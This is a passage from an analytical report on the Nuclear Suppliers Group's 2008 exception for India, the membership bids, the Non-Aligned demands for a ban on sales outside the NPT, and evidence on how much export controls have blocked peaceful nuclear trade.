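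The Nuclear Suppliers Group met again in Vienna on 4 September. Its *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records only that members exchanged views, addressed questions about the American draft and adopted it by consensus. But Hibbs writes that the United States had to put direct pressure on some members. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, an anti-war organisation that opposed the exception, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments.

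The holdouts did win some concessions. The decision refers to a statement of 5 September in which India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, restated his country's commitments on disarmament and non-proliferation. It also lets any member call a meeting if it believes that circumstances require one. But Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted that the text has no provision for another Indian nuclear test. A test would remove one of the stated grounds for the exception but would not itself end it. Hibbs considers the risk of suppliers revoking the exception minimal, because revocation would also require consensus.

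Members adopted the policy "without prejudice to national positions", so no government had to sell to India. This probably made it easier for doubters to consent, since they could let others trade while refusing to themselves. Their consent also shows the limits of a veto in such a group. Recipient states have long wanted a say in the NSG's decisions, but several countries that already had one dropped their objections within about two weeks.

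### Trade after the exception

France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September 2008, ten days before the United States signed its own. India has since made agreements with at least ten NSG members. Most of the visible benefit has been fuel. By April 2026 India was importing fuel for 16 reactors, and its nuclear capacity had grown from about 4 gigawatts in 2007 to 8.8.

Reactor sales have disappointed the exception's supporters. India planned 12 nuclear plants with American and French companies, but Hibbs found in 2024 that none had materialised. Officials in the supplier countries mainly blamed Indian liability law, which let a plant's operator sue the supplier after an accident. India repealed that law in 2025. Business Standard's *India opens nuclear power sector to proven foreign reactor technology* (2026) reported that in August 2026 India published draft rules for private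 companies that wanted to build plants using proven foreign designs.

Some suppliers were also slow to use the exception, and Australia agreed to sell uranium to India only in July 2026. Dutta (2026), in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, attributes uranium exporters' historical caution to India's absence from the treaty. The exception therefore removed a common rule, but individual governments kept treating India as a special risk for years.

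### India compared with a treaty party

Egypt is a useful comparison, because it has full-scope safeguards but no additional protocol. The table sets a party in that position beside India.

| | Party with full-scope safeguards but no additional protocol | India |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to make nuclear weapons | Binding, under Article II | None |
| Nuclear tests | Forbidden by the treaty | Voluntary moratorium |
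| Inspection | All nuclear material | Plants that India has declared civilian |
| Additional protocol | None | Promised for civilian plants |
| Reactors and fuel | May buy | May buy for inspected civilian plants |
| Dual-use goods for nuclear plants | May buy, subject to a licence | May buy for inspected civilian plants, subject to a licence |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Does not meet the 2011 criteria, unless it has a regional inspection arrangement | Does not meet the 2011 criteria, because it lacks full-scope safeguards |
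| Changes to NSG rules | Can read them once published | NSG chair consults it about proposed changes |

India's access to nuclear goods is no better than the treaty party's, and in some respects slightly worse, since its purchases may go only to certain plants. The claim that suppliers treat non-parties better than parties is therefore mostly wrong about access. The complaint that suppliers differentiate too little is well founded, because the party has given up nuclear weapons for good and opened its entire programme, while India has obtained nearly the same goods without doing either.

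The last row of the table is an exception, and it favours India. Under the 2008 decision, the NSG's chair consults India about changes to the guidelines, on the grounds that this will help India apply them. Treaty parties had sought much the same thing for themselves in 1995, without success, and most of them still had no right of consultation when the suppliers gave one to India, a state outside the treaty. It would be hard to find a non-proliferation reason for that difference, because consultation would also help Egypt or Indonesia apply the guidelines more effectively.

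The comparison could shift further in India's favour if suppliers adopted the Vienna Group's proposal to require an additional protocol for every new sale. Egypt, which has no such protocol, could not buy a reactor. India could argue that its protocol for civilian plants meets the condition, although that protocol leaves its military plants closed to inspectors.

### The special-case defence

Defenders of the exception argue that it brought more of India's programme under inspection, committed India to strict export controls and recognised a record unlike that of any other state outside the treaty. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, supported the American agreement with India because he thought it would make India a closer partner in non-proliferation.

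India's plan increased inspection by placing 35 installations on the civilian side, and inspectors can check that imported fuel stays there. But India chose the installations and left eight heavy-water power reactors outside the arrangement. Inspection of a non-nuclear-weapon party is meant to show that the state is not making a bomb, whereas inspection in India can show only that particular material has not gone into one.

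Opponents also feared that imported uranium would free India's own supply for weapons. If so, the nuclear-weapon states that sold India fuel would come close to breaking Article I, which forbids them to assist a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make nuclear weapons. Ashley Tellis, who advised the American negotiators, calculated that India did not need imported uranium to build its arsenal. By his estimate, the eight uninspected reactors could produce more than 12,000 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for over 2,000 bombs, from India's own uranium reserves. If he is right, India could have built a large arsenal without the exception. Imports may still have had an effect, since how much uranium India could mine and process each year may have been a tighter limit than its reserves.

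India did adopt the export controls. Between 2016 and 2018 it also joined three other export-control groups, covering missiles, conventional arms and dual-use goods, and chemical and biological weapons. Opinions of its conduct in those groups are mixed. An official from one NSG government told Hibbs that "India has been difficult", but confidentiality rules prevented the official from giving details. Security Council Resolution 1540 already required part of what India offered.

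On the day of the decision, Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called it a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". The phrase is fair if it means that India had not sold weapons technology to other countries, but it does not fit the history of the 1974 test. The plutonium for that test came from a reactor that used American heavy water, and the supply agreement with the United States did not allow the heavy water to be used for that purpose.

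The record on nuclear sales helps justify treating India and Pakistan differently. In 2004 Pakistan confirmed that its scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nicholas Burns, an American diplomat who helped negotiate with India, cited India's record of not spreading the technology as the reason Pakistan could not expect the same terms. That reason fits the purpose of the suppliers' rules, which is to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not explain why India should be treated the same as states that have neither built weapons nor helped anyone else to do so.

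The 2008 text also contains no general rule. It lists the steps India took but does not offer the same terms to other states that take them. An exception is easier to defend when the criteria are set first and other states can try to meet them. Here the United States first decided on strategic grounds to trade with India, and the group then wrote a justification to fit India's case.

Whether this is a double standard depends on which purpose of the 1992 rule one considers. Inspecting India's civilian plants largely serves the purpose of keeping imported goods out of weapons, but the exception defeats the purpose of reserving nuclear trade for states that have accepted full inspection. The suppliers had claimed the second purpose, and they cite paragraph 12 of Decision 2 as proof that the world shares it. Their 2008 decision departs from both of that paragraph's conditions, because India neither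 accepted full-scope safeguards nor promised to forgo nuclear weapons.

WILPF goes further and says that the exception violates the treaty's rules, which is less certain. The suppliers have long read Article III.2 as requiring inspection only of the goods sold, and on that reading a sale to an inspected Indian plant is lawful. But the sale does break a political commitment that the parties made by consensus in 1995, and developing states can reasonably hold the suppliers to that commitment.

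### China's reactor sales to Pakistan

Pakistan has no exception of its own, yet China has continued to supply it with nuclear power plants. China joined the NSG in 2004 and says that it agreed to supply all these plants before then, so they fall under the 1992 rule's exemption for existing contracts. Hibbs reports that many other members have objected, without success. Any collective response would need China's consent.

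An exemption for existing contracts protects buyers and sellers from a change in the rules after they have committed themselves. That is reasonable when the two sides have already agreed on a particular reactor, but not when they have only a broad promise of cooperation under which China could keep adding reactors for decades. If old agreements that broad counted, a supplier with a sufficiently vague one would never have to apply the rule to that customer.

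After 1992, Russia used another of the rule's exemptions to supply fuel for an Indian power plant, arguing that refusing would create a safety risk. In both cases, a large supplier decided for itself that an exemption applied and ignored the members that disagreed.

By the definition used here, China's sales to Pakistan are a clearer double standard than the India exception. Pakistan did not have to give the seven undertakings that India gave, and its record on spreading enrichment technology is far worse. But the sales are weaker evidence against the NSG, because the group never approved them and many of its members opposed them. They also complicate the Non-Aligned case, because China is both the NSG government most sympathetic to that case and the supplier most at odds with its demand for a ban on sales outside the treaty.

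### The Indian and Pakistani membership bids

For three decades India denounced the NSG as an unjust cartel. In May 2016 it applied to join, and Pakistan applied the same month. The exception had already given India access to the market, so membership would add little trade but would give India a vote in the group.

The NSG's 2001 guidance on new members lists membership of the NPT or an equivalent treaty as a factor to consider, not a strict requirement. France was a founding member of the group while still outside the NPT. India has asked the group to judge its application on its own merits. Pakistan, with Chinese support, wants criteria that would apply equally to every state outside the NPT.

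In Seoul in June 2016, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided only to keep discussing the participation of states outside the treaty (World Nuclear News, *No decision on India's NSG membership*, 2016). Later that year Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group who now heads the IAEA, drafted criteria for admitting them. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported the Arms Control Association's view that the draft would let India in and leave Pakistan out. The draft included a provision to stop India from blocking Pakistan later. One member objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the draft favoured India.

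The order in which the two join is a problem with no easy solution. If one joined first, it could veto the other's admission indefinitely. If the group took away that veto, it would weaken the consensus rule that gives every other member its influence.

China, the best-known opponent, says that admitting India alone would be discriminatory. Hibbs found in 2024 that other significant suppliers, in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific, did not want India or Pakistan in the group at that time, although some had publicly supported India. *Player or pawn?* (Batool 2023) reports that the annual meetings of 2022 and 2023 also ended without a decision. Jordan and Namibia, both parties to the treaty, have applied as well, but when Hibbs wrote, the group had made no decision on any new member since 2018.

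The position in 2026 is much the same. In January the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) listed the obstacles to India's bid to join the NSG as the consensus rule, China, some European states and India's absence from the treaty. The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reported that Slovakia had reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to the bid in June. The NSG's statement at the 2022 review conference mentioned continuing talks on states outside the treaty, but the group's corresponding statement this May, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), did not.

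If the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted India, a state outside the treaty would help set the conditions of sale for states inside it. India could vote on whether Egypt needs an additional protocol to buy a reactor, while Egypt would have no vote on India's purchases. The suppliers have not yet had to defend that arrangement because they are deadlocked over India's admission.

### The Non-Aligned demand for a total ban

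The Non-Aligned states want fewer controls on nuclear sales to treaty parties, but stricter controls on sales to non-parties than the NSG has ever imposed. In 2010 the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties asked that full-scope safeguards and adherence to the NPT be conditions of any nuclear cooperation with a non-party. This amounts to a complete ban, because a state that adheres to the treaty becomes a party. The group also called on parties not to give non-parties any "status or recognition" contrary to the treaty. Two years earlier, Indian Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had welcomed the NSG's exception for India partly as a recognition of India's status.

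The 2026 statement by the Non-Aligned Movement is worded more loosely. It calls for a "total and complete prohibition" on transfers to states that are outside the treaty "and whose nuclear facilities are not subject to" IAEA safeguards. A supplier could answer that India's civilian plants are subject to those safeguards, so the ban does not cover sales to them. The wording allows this reading, although the group almost certainly does not intend it, given its earlier papers. The statement also describes the prohibition as "stipulated in the Treaty", but Article III.2 permits sales to states outside the treaty under safeguards.

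These demands are consistent with the group's wish for freer trade among parties. Article IV gives its rights to "all the Parties to the Treaty", so states outside have no claim under it. The group's principle is that a state should be able to buy nuclear goods if, and only if, it has joined the treaty and accepted full-scope safeguards. Under that principle, Egypt could buy an enrichment plant, but India could not buy a fuel rod. This is a single standard and simpler than the one the suppliers apply, though Iraq's history suggests it may be too generous to parties.

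The group's position has other weaknesses. It objects when suppliers add conditions that the treaty does not contain, but a total ban on sales to states outside the treaty would be such a condition. The group can reply that the parties approved something close to such a ban in paragraph 12, but never approved making an additional protocol a condition of sale. That reply is sound, but by making it the group accepts that the parties can tighten supply rules without amending the treaty.

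The group is also selective about whom it names. Its 2010 paper calls for a strict ban on nuclear cooperation with Israel, which is not a member of the wider Non-Aligned Movement, and asks treaty parties to disclose past transfers to it. The paper's passages on other states outside the treaty name no country, though India and Pakistan, both members of the Movement, were the ones then buying reactors and fuel.

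The most practical difficulty is enforcement. A ban works only if every exporter observes it, and the treaty has no body that could make China stop selling reactors to Pakistan or Australia stop selling uranium to India. Exporters would have to agree on which goods the ban covers, share information about orders and accept that none of them could exempt itself. To do this, they would need a supplier group with stronger powers over its members than the NSG has.

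## How much peaceful nuclear trade the controls have blocked

The fifth premise of the Non-Aligned argument is that the suppliers' rules actually reduce developing states' access to nuclear technology. Testing this requires knowing how much more those states would have bought without the rules, which nobody has measured. The available evidence is indirect, and neither side has done much to improve it.

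The Non-Aligned group's 2026 statement cited no refused licence. That omission is partly excusable, because the seller applies for the licence and the seller's government keeps the records. An electricity company in Indonesia, for example, may learn only that its order won't be filled. Still, the group's more than 100 governments could ask their own power companies and hospitals what they had been unable to obtain, and publish the answers.

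### The licensing figures

Maletta and colleagues report that the NSG neither collects nor publishes data on the licences its members approve or refuse. The NSG claimed in a 2022 paper that its members have refused licences to few NPT parties, and repeated the claim this May in a revision circulated as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). According to the paper, members refused these parties only when they had good reason to believe that the item could contribute to proliferation, and almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes.

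The claim may well be true. Members notify one another when they refuse a dual-use export, so they have some basis for it. But the paper gives no number and names no country, so outsiders cannot check it. It also counts parties rather than orders, so a party that suppliers had turned down fifty times would count once.

The European Union, whose member states all belong to the NSG, publishes more about refusals. In 2022 its governments refused 813 export licences for dual-use goods, worth 0.04 per cent of total EU exports. In 2024 they refused 487, worth €0.2 billion or 0.01 per cent of exports, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

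That comparison favours the controls because total exports include cars, wine and everything else that needs no licence. The share would be tiny almost whatever licensing officials did. The Commission's own data allow fairer comparisons.

| Refusals in 2024, compared with | Share |
|---|---|
| Value of all goods exported from the EU | 0.01% |
| Value of licensed dual-use trade | About 0.3% |
| Number of decisions on individual licences | About 2.6% |

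The last row is based on the assumption that every refusal concerned an individual licence, which covers one exporter and one foreign customer. Even on that assumption, officials approved about 97 of every 100 applications.

Nuclear goods also made up the largest category of individual licences by value, at €12.2 billion, or 36 per cent of the total. Europe therefore licenses a great deal of nuclear trade, but the figures do not show how much of it goes to developing members of the treaty. Across all dual-use goods, China was the largest destination for individual licences, and India, which is outside the treaty, came fifth with €1 billion.

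The Commission does not break the refusals down by type of goods, so they could include encryption software, aircraft engines or chemicals as well as reactor parts. A breakdown by the EU's ten categories would only partly show which refusals were nuclear, because many of the NSG's dual-use items, such as machine tools, fall under "materials processing" rather than the nuclear heading. More openness is possible, since Britain, another NSG member, publishes its licensing decisions country by country in the Department for Business and Trade's *Strategic export controls* (2026).

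### Orders that never reach a licensing office

A low refusal rate can mean that controls are light, or that exporters know the rules and do not apply when they expect to be refused. No sensible company would prepare a bid for an enrichment plant in a country that fails the NSG's 2011 criteria, so the refusal statistics would not include that sale.

American law provides a larger example. The United States makes its major nuclear exports under "123 agreements", named after a section of its Atomic Energy Act, which set non-proliferation conditions in advance. Maletta and colleagues count 25 of them, covering 49 countries, the IAEA and Euratom (the European nuclear community). Most parties to the NPT therefore have none. An American manufacturer cannot simply apply to sell a reactor to one of these countries, so the US government has no application to refuse.

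Even when a sale goes ahead, its conditions can require the buyer to give something up. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own soil, and it went on to buy four power reactors from South Korea. Trade figures include the sale but not this concession. The Emirates may have thought the concession was minor, but other governments have refused to make it.

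Delays also cost money, because interest accrues on a reactor project's loans in the meantime. Governments exchange formal assurances before a transfer, which takes time, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group offers a good-practice document on processing them efficiently. Its members presumably think some governments are too slow, but no published figure shows how long buyers wait.

Refusal statistics can also overstate how much peaceful trade the controls have blocked. A buyer that one country turns down may find another seller and still get the technology, after losing some time or money. And some of the refused goods would have gone to weapons programmes, which Article IV does not protect.

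### Why countries build nuclear power stations, or do not

Researchers have studied the spread of nuclear power for other reasons, mostly related to energy and climate policy. Their work can show whether ordinary economic and political causes explain which countries have reactors. If they do, export controls can account for less of the difference between countries.

The most useful study is *Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021). It covers 79 countries that had a large enough electricity grid and had at some time stated an interest in nuclear power, though only 34 of them had it. The study examines when, if ever, each country connected its first sizable commercial reactor between 1950 and 2018. It uses logistic regression to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the odds of a country doing so in a given year.

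Countries were more likely to succeed if they had large economies, fast-growing demand for electricity, dependence on imported energy and close ties to a major supplier. Accidents, competing technologies and the pursuit of nuclear weapons mattered much less. A summary from IIIEE, the institute at Lund University where Cherp works, adds that Western suppliers have weakened and that the high cost and long payback period of reactors put off investors in liberalised electricity markets.

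Other studies also emphasise domestic conditions. *Democratic quality and nuclear power* (Neumann et al., 2020) examined 166 countries from 1960 to 2017, using measures of democracy and the possession of nuclear warheads. An earlier version, *Nuclear Power, Democracy, Development, and Nuclear Warheads* (Sorge, Neumann et al., 2019), found that less democratic countries were more likely to introduce nuclear power, and that countries with at least one warhead were more likely to keep using it. *Challenges in nuclear energy adoption* (Kim, Yasmine et al., 2024) examined why many interested countries had deferred or dropped their plans, and pointed to major accidents and changes of national leader.

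None of this work isolates the effect of export controls. Brutschin and colleagues list all their variables, and none records whether a supplier refused a sale or what conditions it set. The closest proxy is the pursuit of nuclear weapons, since suppliers should be most reluctant to sell to a country they suspect of wanting a bomb. Its small effect might mean that this reluctance rarely decides the outcome, or that it is offset by the tendency of governments that want a bomb to spend more on nuclear technology.

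The timing makes the effect of the controls hard to test. Only China, Pakistan and Romania connected a first sizable reactor between 1990 and 2010, and the NSG tightened its rules in 1992. Brutschin and colleagues attribute the lack of newcomers in the early 1990s to a shortage of countries that had both rapidly growing demand and the capacity to build, with or without foreign help. Their model includes a variable for the years after 1991 to capture the end of the Soviet Union, but that variable would also pick up any effect of the new NSG rules.

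The 1992 rules probably had little effect on treaty members, because they had already accepted full-scope safeguards. Of the three countries, the new condition was meant to shut out only Pakistan, which still got its reactor.

Brutschin and colleagues included only countries that had declared an interest in nuclear power, so their sample could hide some harm. It would omit a government that never announced a plan because it had concluded early on that nobody would sell to it.

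Matthew Fuhrmann's *Splitting Atoms* (2012) comes closest to testing whether the treaty opened the nuclear market to its members. According to Brutschin and colleagues, it found no correlation between ratifying the NPT and building nuclear power plants. Developing states could cite this as a sign that membership brought them little, but it is weak evidence that suppliers held them back, because most countries joined the treaty whether or not they planned to use nuclear power.

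Supplier politics do affect who gets help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers mostly used them to strengthen allies, to court the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. These preferences matter because there are so few suppliers. Six countries provided the equipment for all but one of the states that introduced nuclear power before 1998. A developing country without good relations with any of them was at a real disadvantage, but it would have faced the same disadvantage without the NSG.

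### Export controls and high-technology trade

Suppliers also claim that their controls increase trade. The main statistical support comes from Pryor and Preble's *Tracking the Implementation of Strategic Trade Controls* (2024). According to Maletta and colleagues' summary of the finding, countries that adopt their own export controls also tend to export and import more high-technology and dual-use goods. Some officials in countries that recently adopted controls report the same experience.

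The correlation does not show that controls caused the trade. A country with a growing electronics industry has more goods to control and more foreign partners asking it to control them, so the trade may have come first. A capable government could also produce both. A better test would compare changes in trade after countries adopted controls with changes over the same period in similar countries that did not.

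Even if adopting export controls caused a country's imports to rise, that would only partly support the suppliers' case. Since 2005 the NSG has treated a buyer's own export controls as a condition for selling it nuclear goods. If imports rise once a country meets that condition, suppliers may have been withholding sales until then. The finding also covers high-technology goods in general, so it is little evidence about trade in reactors.

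### Power reactors

Reactor projects under way in mid-2024 are direct evidence that the rules leave the power reactor market open to treaty members. Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye were building their first nuclear power reactors. *Potential Nuclear Newcomer Countries*, from the Austrian government's BMK, reports that the Russian nuclear industry was carrying out all three projects. Russia belongs to the NSG, and Bangladesh and Egypt belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. Egypt is buying its reactors without an additional protocol, which the Vienna Group's proposal would not allow.

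Suppliers' rules had little to do with Türkiye's earlier failures to build a first nuclear plant. Brutschin and colleagues cite research attributing at least four failed attempts since the 1950s to political instability.

Many more countries are interested in nuclear power than are building reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Emerging Nuclear Energy Countries* counts about 35 considering, planning or starting programmes, though the association represents the industry and has reason to count generously. DIW Berlin's *Nuclear Power Worldwide*, from a German economic institute that opposes encouraging newcomers, calls most such plans vague and often delayed or abandoned, and finds no economic case for them. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Many Countries Are Ready for Nuclear-Powered Electricity?* describes a comparison of 126 countries in which weak institutions were a major obstacle.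 These sources disagree about whether nuclear power is a good idea, but they all focus mainly on obstacles in the buyer's own economy and government.

A supplier can obstruct a reactor without using the NSG's trigger list, as happened at Bushehr in Iran. German companies began building a power station there in 1975. Revolution and the war with Iraq stopped the work, Germany declined to resume it, and Russia took over in 1995. In 1998 Ukraine, under American pressure, withdrew from a contract to supply the turbines, which turn steam into electricity and are not on the list. Iran was then a treaty member with full-scope safeguards, and the IAEA had not yet confirmed its undeclared nuclear work.

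A Russian manufacturer supplied the equipment instead, and the plant joined the grid in 2011. Iran therefore still got a power reactor, although the refusals probably added to the delay and cost. The pressure came from Washington rather than from a rule of the group, so the case fits the Non-Aligned complaint about "politically motivated restrictions" better than the complaint about supplier clubs.

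So the fifth premise is weak for power reactors. Controls may have made some projects slower or more expensive, but the evidence does not show that they have generally kept compliant treaty members from buying reactors.

### Enrichment, reprocessing and other fuel technology

The premise is much stronger for the technologies that make or recycle nuclear fuel. The record contains no refusals only because suppliers openly restrict these sales and few buyers expect a request to succeed.

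South Korea, an early case, joined the NPT in April 1975 while it was arranging to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States correctly suspected that South Korea was pursuing a bomb, so it pressed France and South Korea to drop the sale and threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civilian reactors. South Korea gave up the plant in early 1976.

That threat worked because nuclear power makes a country dependent on foreign suppliers. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, sanctions over suspected weapons programmes generally cut off nuclear supplies, and few countries build reactors abroad. Such a cut-off could be ruinously expensive for a state that relies on nuclear electricity. A supplier may never have to refuse a licence if the buyer believes it would.

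The outcome was different when China, again under American pressure, dropped plans in 1997 to supply Iran with a uranium conversion plant. China had not yet joined the NSG. Iran then built its own plant at Isfahan. The refusal delayed Iran and cost it money, and it made Iran's nuclear programme more self-reliant and harder for outside governments to influence.

In both cases the supplier countries had serious grounds for suspicion, so neither shows how they would treat a state with a clean record. The NSG's written criteria from 2011 give a better idea, because they rule out a sale to a country like Egypt however good its record.

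The economic damage is harder to estimate. A country with one or two reactors can usually buy fuel abroad for less than it would cost to enrich its own. If the controls keep it from enriching, it mainly loses protection against a supplier that later stops deliveries. That fear was behind the failed talks on assured supply in the 1980s, and it is reasonable for a government on poor terms with the main exporters. South Korea managed without the French plant and later became an exporter of reactors, but it had the United States as an ally throughout.

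### Medicine, farming and research

Most developing countries have no reactor to fuel and are mainly interested in other uses of nuclear technology. Doctors use radiation to diagnose and treat cancer. Plant breeders use it to produce new crop varieties, and farm agencies use it to control insect pests. Other nuclear techniques trace pollution and locate groundwater.

Export controls affect this work less. The trigger list covers research reactors but not radiotherapy machines, and the dual-use rules can cover some laboratory equipment. National sanctions may also obstruct it, as Cuba and Iran have complained. But for most hospitals and farm projects, the obstacle is a lack of money.

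The IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme is the main channel for nuclear assistance. It trains staff, buys equipment and advises governments on nuclear safety and security. Projects must be peaceful and meet safety and security standards, and those in four areas of sensitive technology face extra conditions. Maletta and colleagues note that the programme does not explicitly require a full-scope safeguards agreement. A state can therefore receive aid without accepting the inspections that the NPT requires of members without nuclear weapons, so here too the treaty gives its members less of an advantage than they might expect.

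Governments pay for the programme largely through voluntary contributions to a Technical Cooperation Fund, while the IAEA funds most of its inspections from compulsory dues. Some approved projects therefore have to wait for a donor. In its May statement, the Non-Aligned Movement asked for a higher funding target, partly to carry out these projects, and for "sustainable and predictable" financing. This complaint is more specific than anything in the statement about export controls, and donor governments could resolve it without changing any NSG rules.

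Suppliers can point to two additions. In 2010 the IAEA launched the Peaceful Uses Initiative to raise extra contributions for technical cooperation and unfunded projects. Its weakness, like the main fund's, is that it depends on what donors choose to give. At the 2022 review conference, a group of treaty parties started the Sustained Dialogue on Peaceful Uses, following a working paper by Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States, all NSG members. The dialogue brings together officials, companies and development agencies to find new opportunities for cooperation. It created no new fund, so projects waiting for money in 2022 still had to find donors.

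## What the objections changed

Developing states have objected to the supplier groups for about fifty years, long enough to judge what the objections changed separately from whether they were right. The dispute could have broken consensus on the treaty, restrained the suppliers, changed how they behave, or moved to another forum. The evidence is strongest for the move to another forum, and most of that evidence is recent.

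### The failed review conferences

Six review conferences have ended without an agreed outcome. If the dispute over exports were seriously damaging relations among the treaty's members, it should be one of the causes of these failures.

| Conference | What blocked agreement | Part played by export controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Disarmament; full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply | One of two causes |
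| 1990 | A nuclear test ban; promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them | None; a committee had settled a compromise |
| 2005 | The agenda and the standing of earlier disarmament commitments | Secondary at most |
| 2015 | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | None apparent |
| 2022 | References to Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant | Disputed, but not the cause |
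| 2026 | Wording on Iran's nuclear programme | Disputed, but not the cause |

Accounts differ on what blocked agreement at the 1980 conference. The United Nations Secretariat cited both disarmament and the dispute over requiring full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. But the conference's president, whom Stoiber quotes, reported "almost complete unanimity" on the articles covering safeguards and peaceful use, and called only the progress on disarmament "disappointing". Delegates may have agreed on most of the wording and left the condition of supply unresolved. Either way, disarmament was probably the larger obstacle, and the disputed condition mattered only for sales to states outside the treaty.

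The 1990 conference broke down over disarmament, but delegates had already agreed on the export text about the Zangger Committee.

The 2005 conference is the hardest to classify. Delegates spent much of the month arguing about the agenda, especially whether the disarmament commitments of 2000 still counted. They also disagreed about access to fuel technology, because the United States had brought its proposal to limit enrichment sales to states that already had working plants. Stoiber had predicted in 2003 that Iran's undeclared programme might revive the argument over whether the "fullest possible exchange" includes enrichment. That argument added to the ill feeling, but the conference was in trouble before delegates reached it.

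The causes of the last three failures are clearer. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over the Middle East proposal, and that Russia objected in 2022 to passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In 2026 the American delegation insisted on a line saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (Arms Control Association, 2026) also attributes the 2026 failure to the dispute between the United States and Iran.

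The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that he would not put his draft to a decision. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy 2026) explains that doing so would have forced one of the two governments to block it in public. The dispute loosely concerned Article IV, because Iran claims a right to enrich, but it had little to do with what suppliers sell or on what terms.

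Viet had already removed other contentious passages on North Korea, the Zaporizhzhia plant and US nuclear weapons on allies' territory. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes no deletions or disputes about export controls. Elbahtimy thinks other unresolved differences could also have blocked the draft, and that the cuts left many of the treaty's usual supporters indifferent to whether the draft passed. The cuts he lists concern disarmament, nuclear safety and reporting by the nuclear-weapon states, so export controls explain little of that indifference.

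Any developing state could have used the consensus rule to block a document over export controls, but none appears to have done so since 1980. This is probably because a government that blocks the document also loses its passages on disarmament, which most of these states care about more. Stoiber found that Article IV caused less controversy in the drafting than other provisions.

Developing states had their best opportunity to change the export rules in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term was ending and the parties had to decide how long to extend it. The parties extended it indefinitely. Developing states received the call for transparency in export controls in paragraph 17 of Decision 2, which left every condition of supply in place. No state has left the treaty over export controls since then.

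### Why the NSG stopped meeting

The full NSG did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. This looks like the objection's greatest success, and there is good evidence that the suppliers worried about how developing states would react. Stewart found British records of French officials telling the Americans in June 1977 that France would oppose further meetings. The officials said this was mainly because France expected developing countries to object, as they had always been suspicious of the group. Some suppliers also wanted to wait until after the 1980 review conference because nuclear exports had become a sensitive subject.

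The suppliers gave a different reason. According to the Secretariat, they felt they could do little that the Zangger Committee, which was still meeting regularly, could not. This is hard to accept, because the Committee could not list dual-use goods and France did not take part in it. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union also pressed for the NSG to continue, so several members thought it had work left.

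Stewart gives most weight to France's refusal to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. France had said from the start that it would not agree to any institution to formalise the suppliers' decisions. Its officials did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western governments restricted technology exports to communist states. Because France would not change its position, another meeting could not have settled the main question.

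American priorities had changed too. The Carter administration took office in January 1977 determined to stop the spread of reprocessing, and it put its effort into the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of non-proliferation, reported opposition in mid-1977 to holding another NSG meeting before that study was complete. He later told Stewart that the study had in effect shelved the question of full-scope safeguards.

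The dates help separate these explanations. Both the fuel-cycle study and the review conference were over by the end of 1980, so waiting for them can explain only the first three of the thirteen years of inactivity. Developing states were still hostile in 1991, but the suppliers met anyway, and a year later they adopted the dual-use list, which was bound to provoke more hostility. The difference was that inspectors had uncovered Iraq's weapons programme and France was now ready to accept full-scope safeguards.

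Fear of criticism therefore probably helped to stop the meetings but did little to prolong the pause. Even its role in stopping them in 1977 is uncertain. France had its own reasons to avoid another session, and concern for developing countries sounded better than its refusal to accept full-scope safeguards. But French officials told Britain that they would not block a meeting if the others generally wanted one, which suggests that they were not simply looking for an excuse.

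The pause did very little for compliant buyers, because the London guidelines stayed in force throughout. Pakistan gained more, because the suppliers had no forum in which to agree on controls for the dual-use goods it was buying. Britain approached other governments one by one but was wary of involving the Soviet Union, fearing that Moscow would use the matter to draw Pakistan closer. Some governments adopted controls during the 1980s, but Stewart describes the process as slow and the coverage as very uneven.

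Members of the group twice considered admitting buyers. In November 1975 they discussed adding developing "customer" countries, which they thought could include India and Pakistan, but reached no decision. Before the 1991 meeting, the Soviet representative in Vienna told Britain that the group should not reconvene in its old form and should include major customers such as India. The organisers classified the meeting as informal partly to accommodate him. When Britain checked with the Soviet government, it welcomed the resumption and regretted only the absence of emerging suppliers.

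### Publication, outreach and softer language

The suppliers now explain themselves much more than they once did. In the 1970s the London group tried to keep its work secret, but leaks to the press led to accusations that it was a cartel. Stewart reports that members wanted to publish their rules partly to stave off this criticism. They also wanted companies to see the rules so that they could comply with them. The decision to publish was one of the group's last before the long pause.

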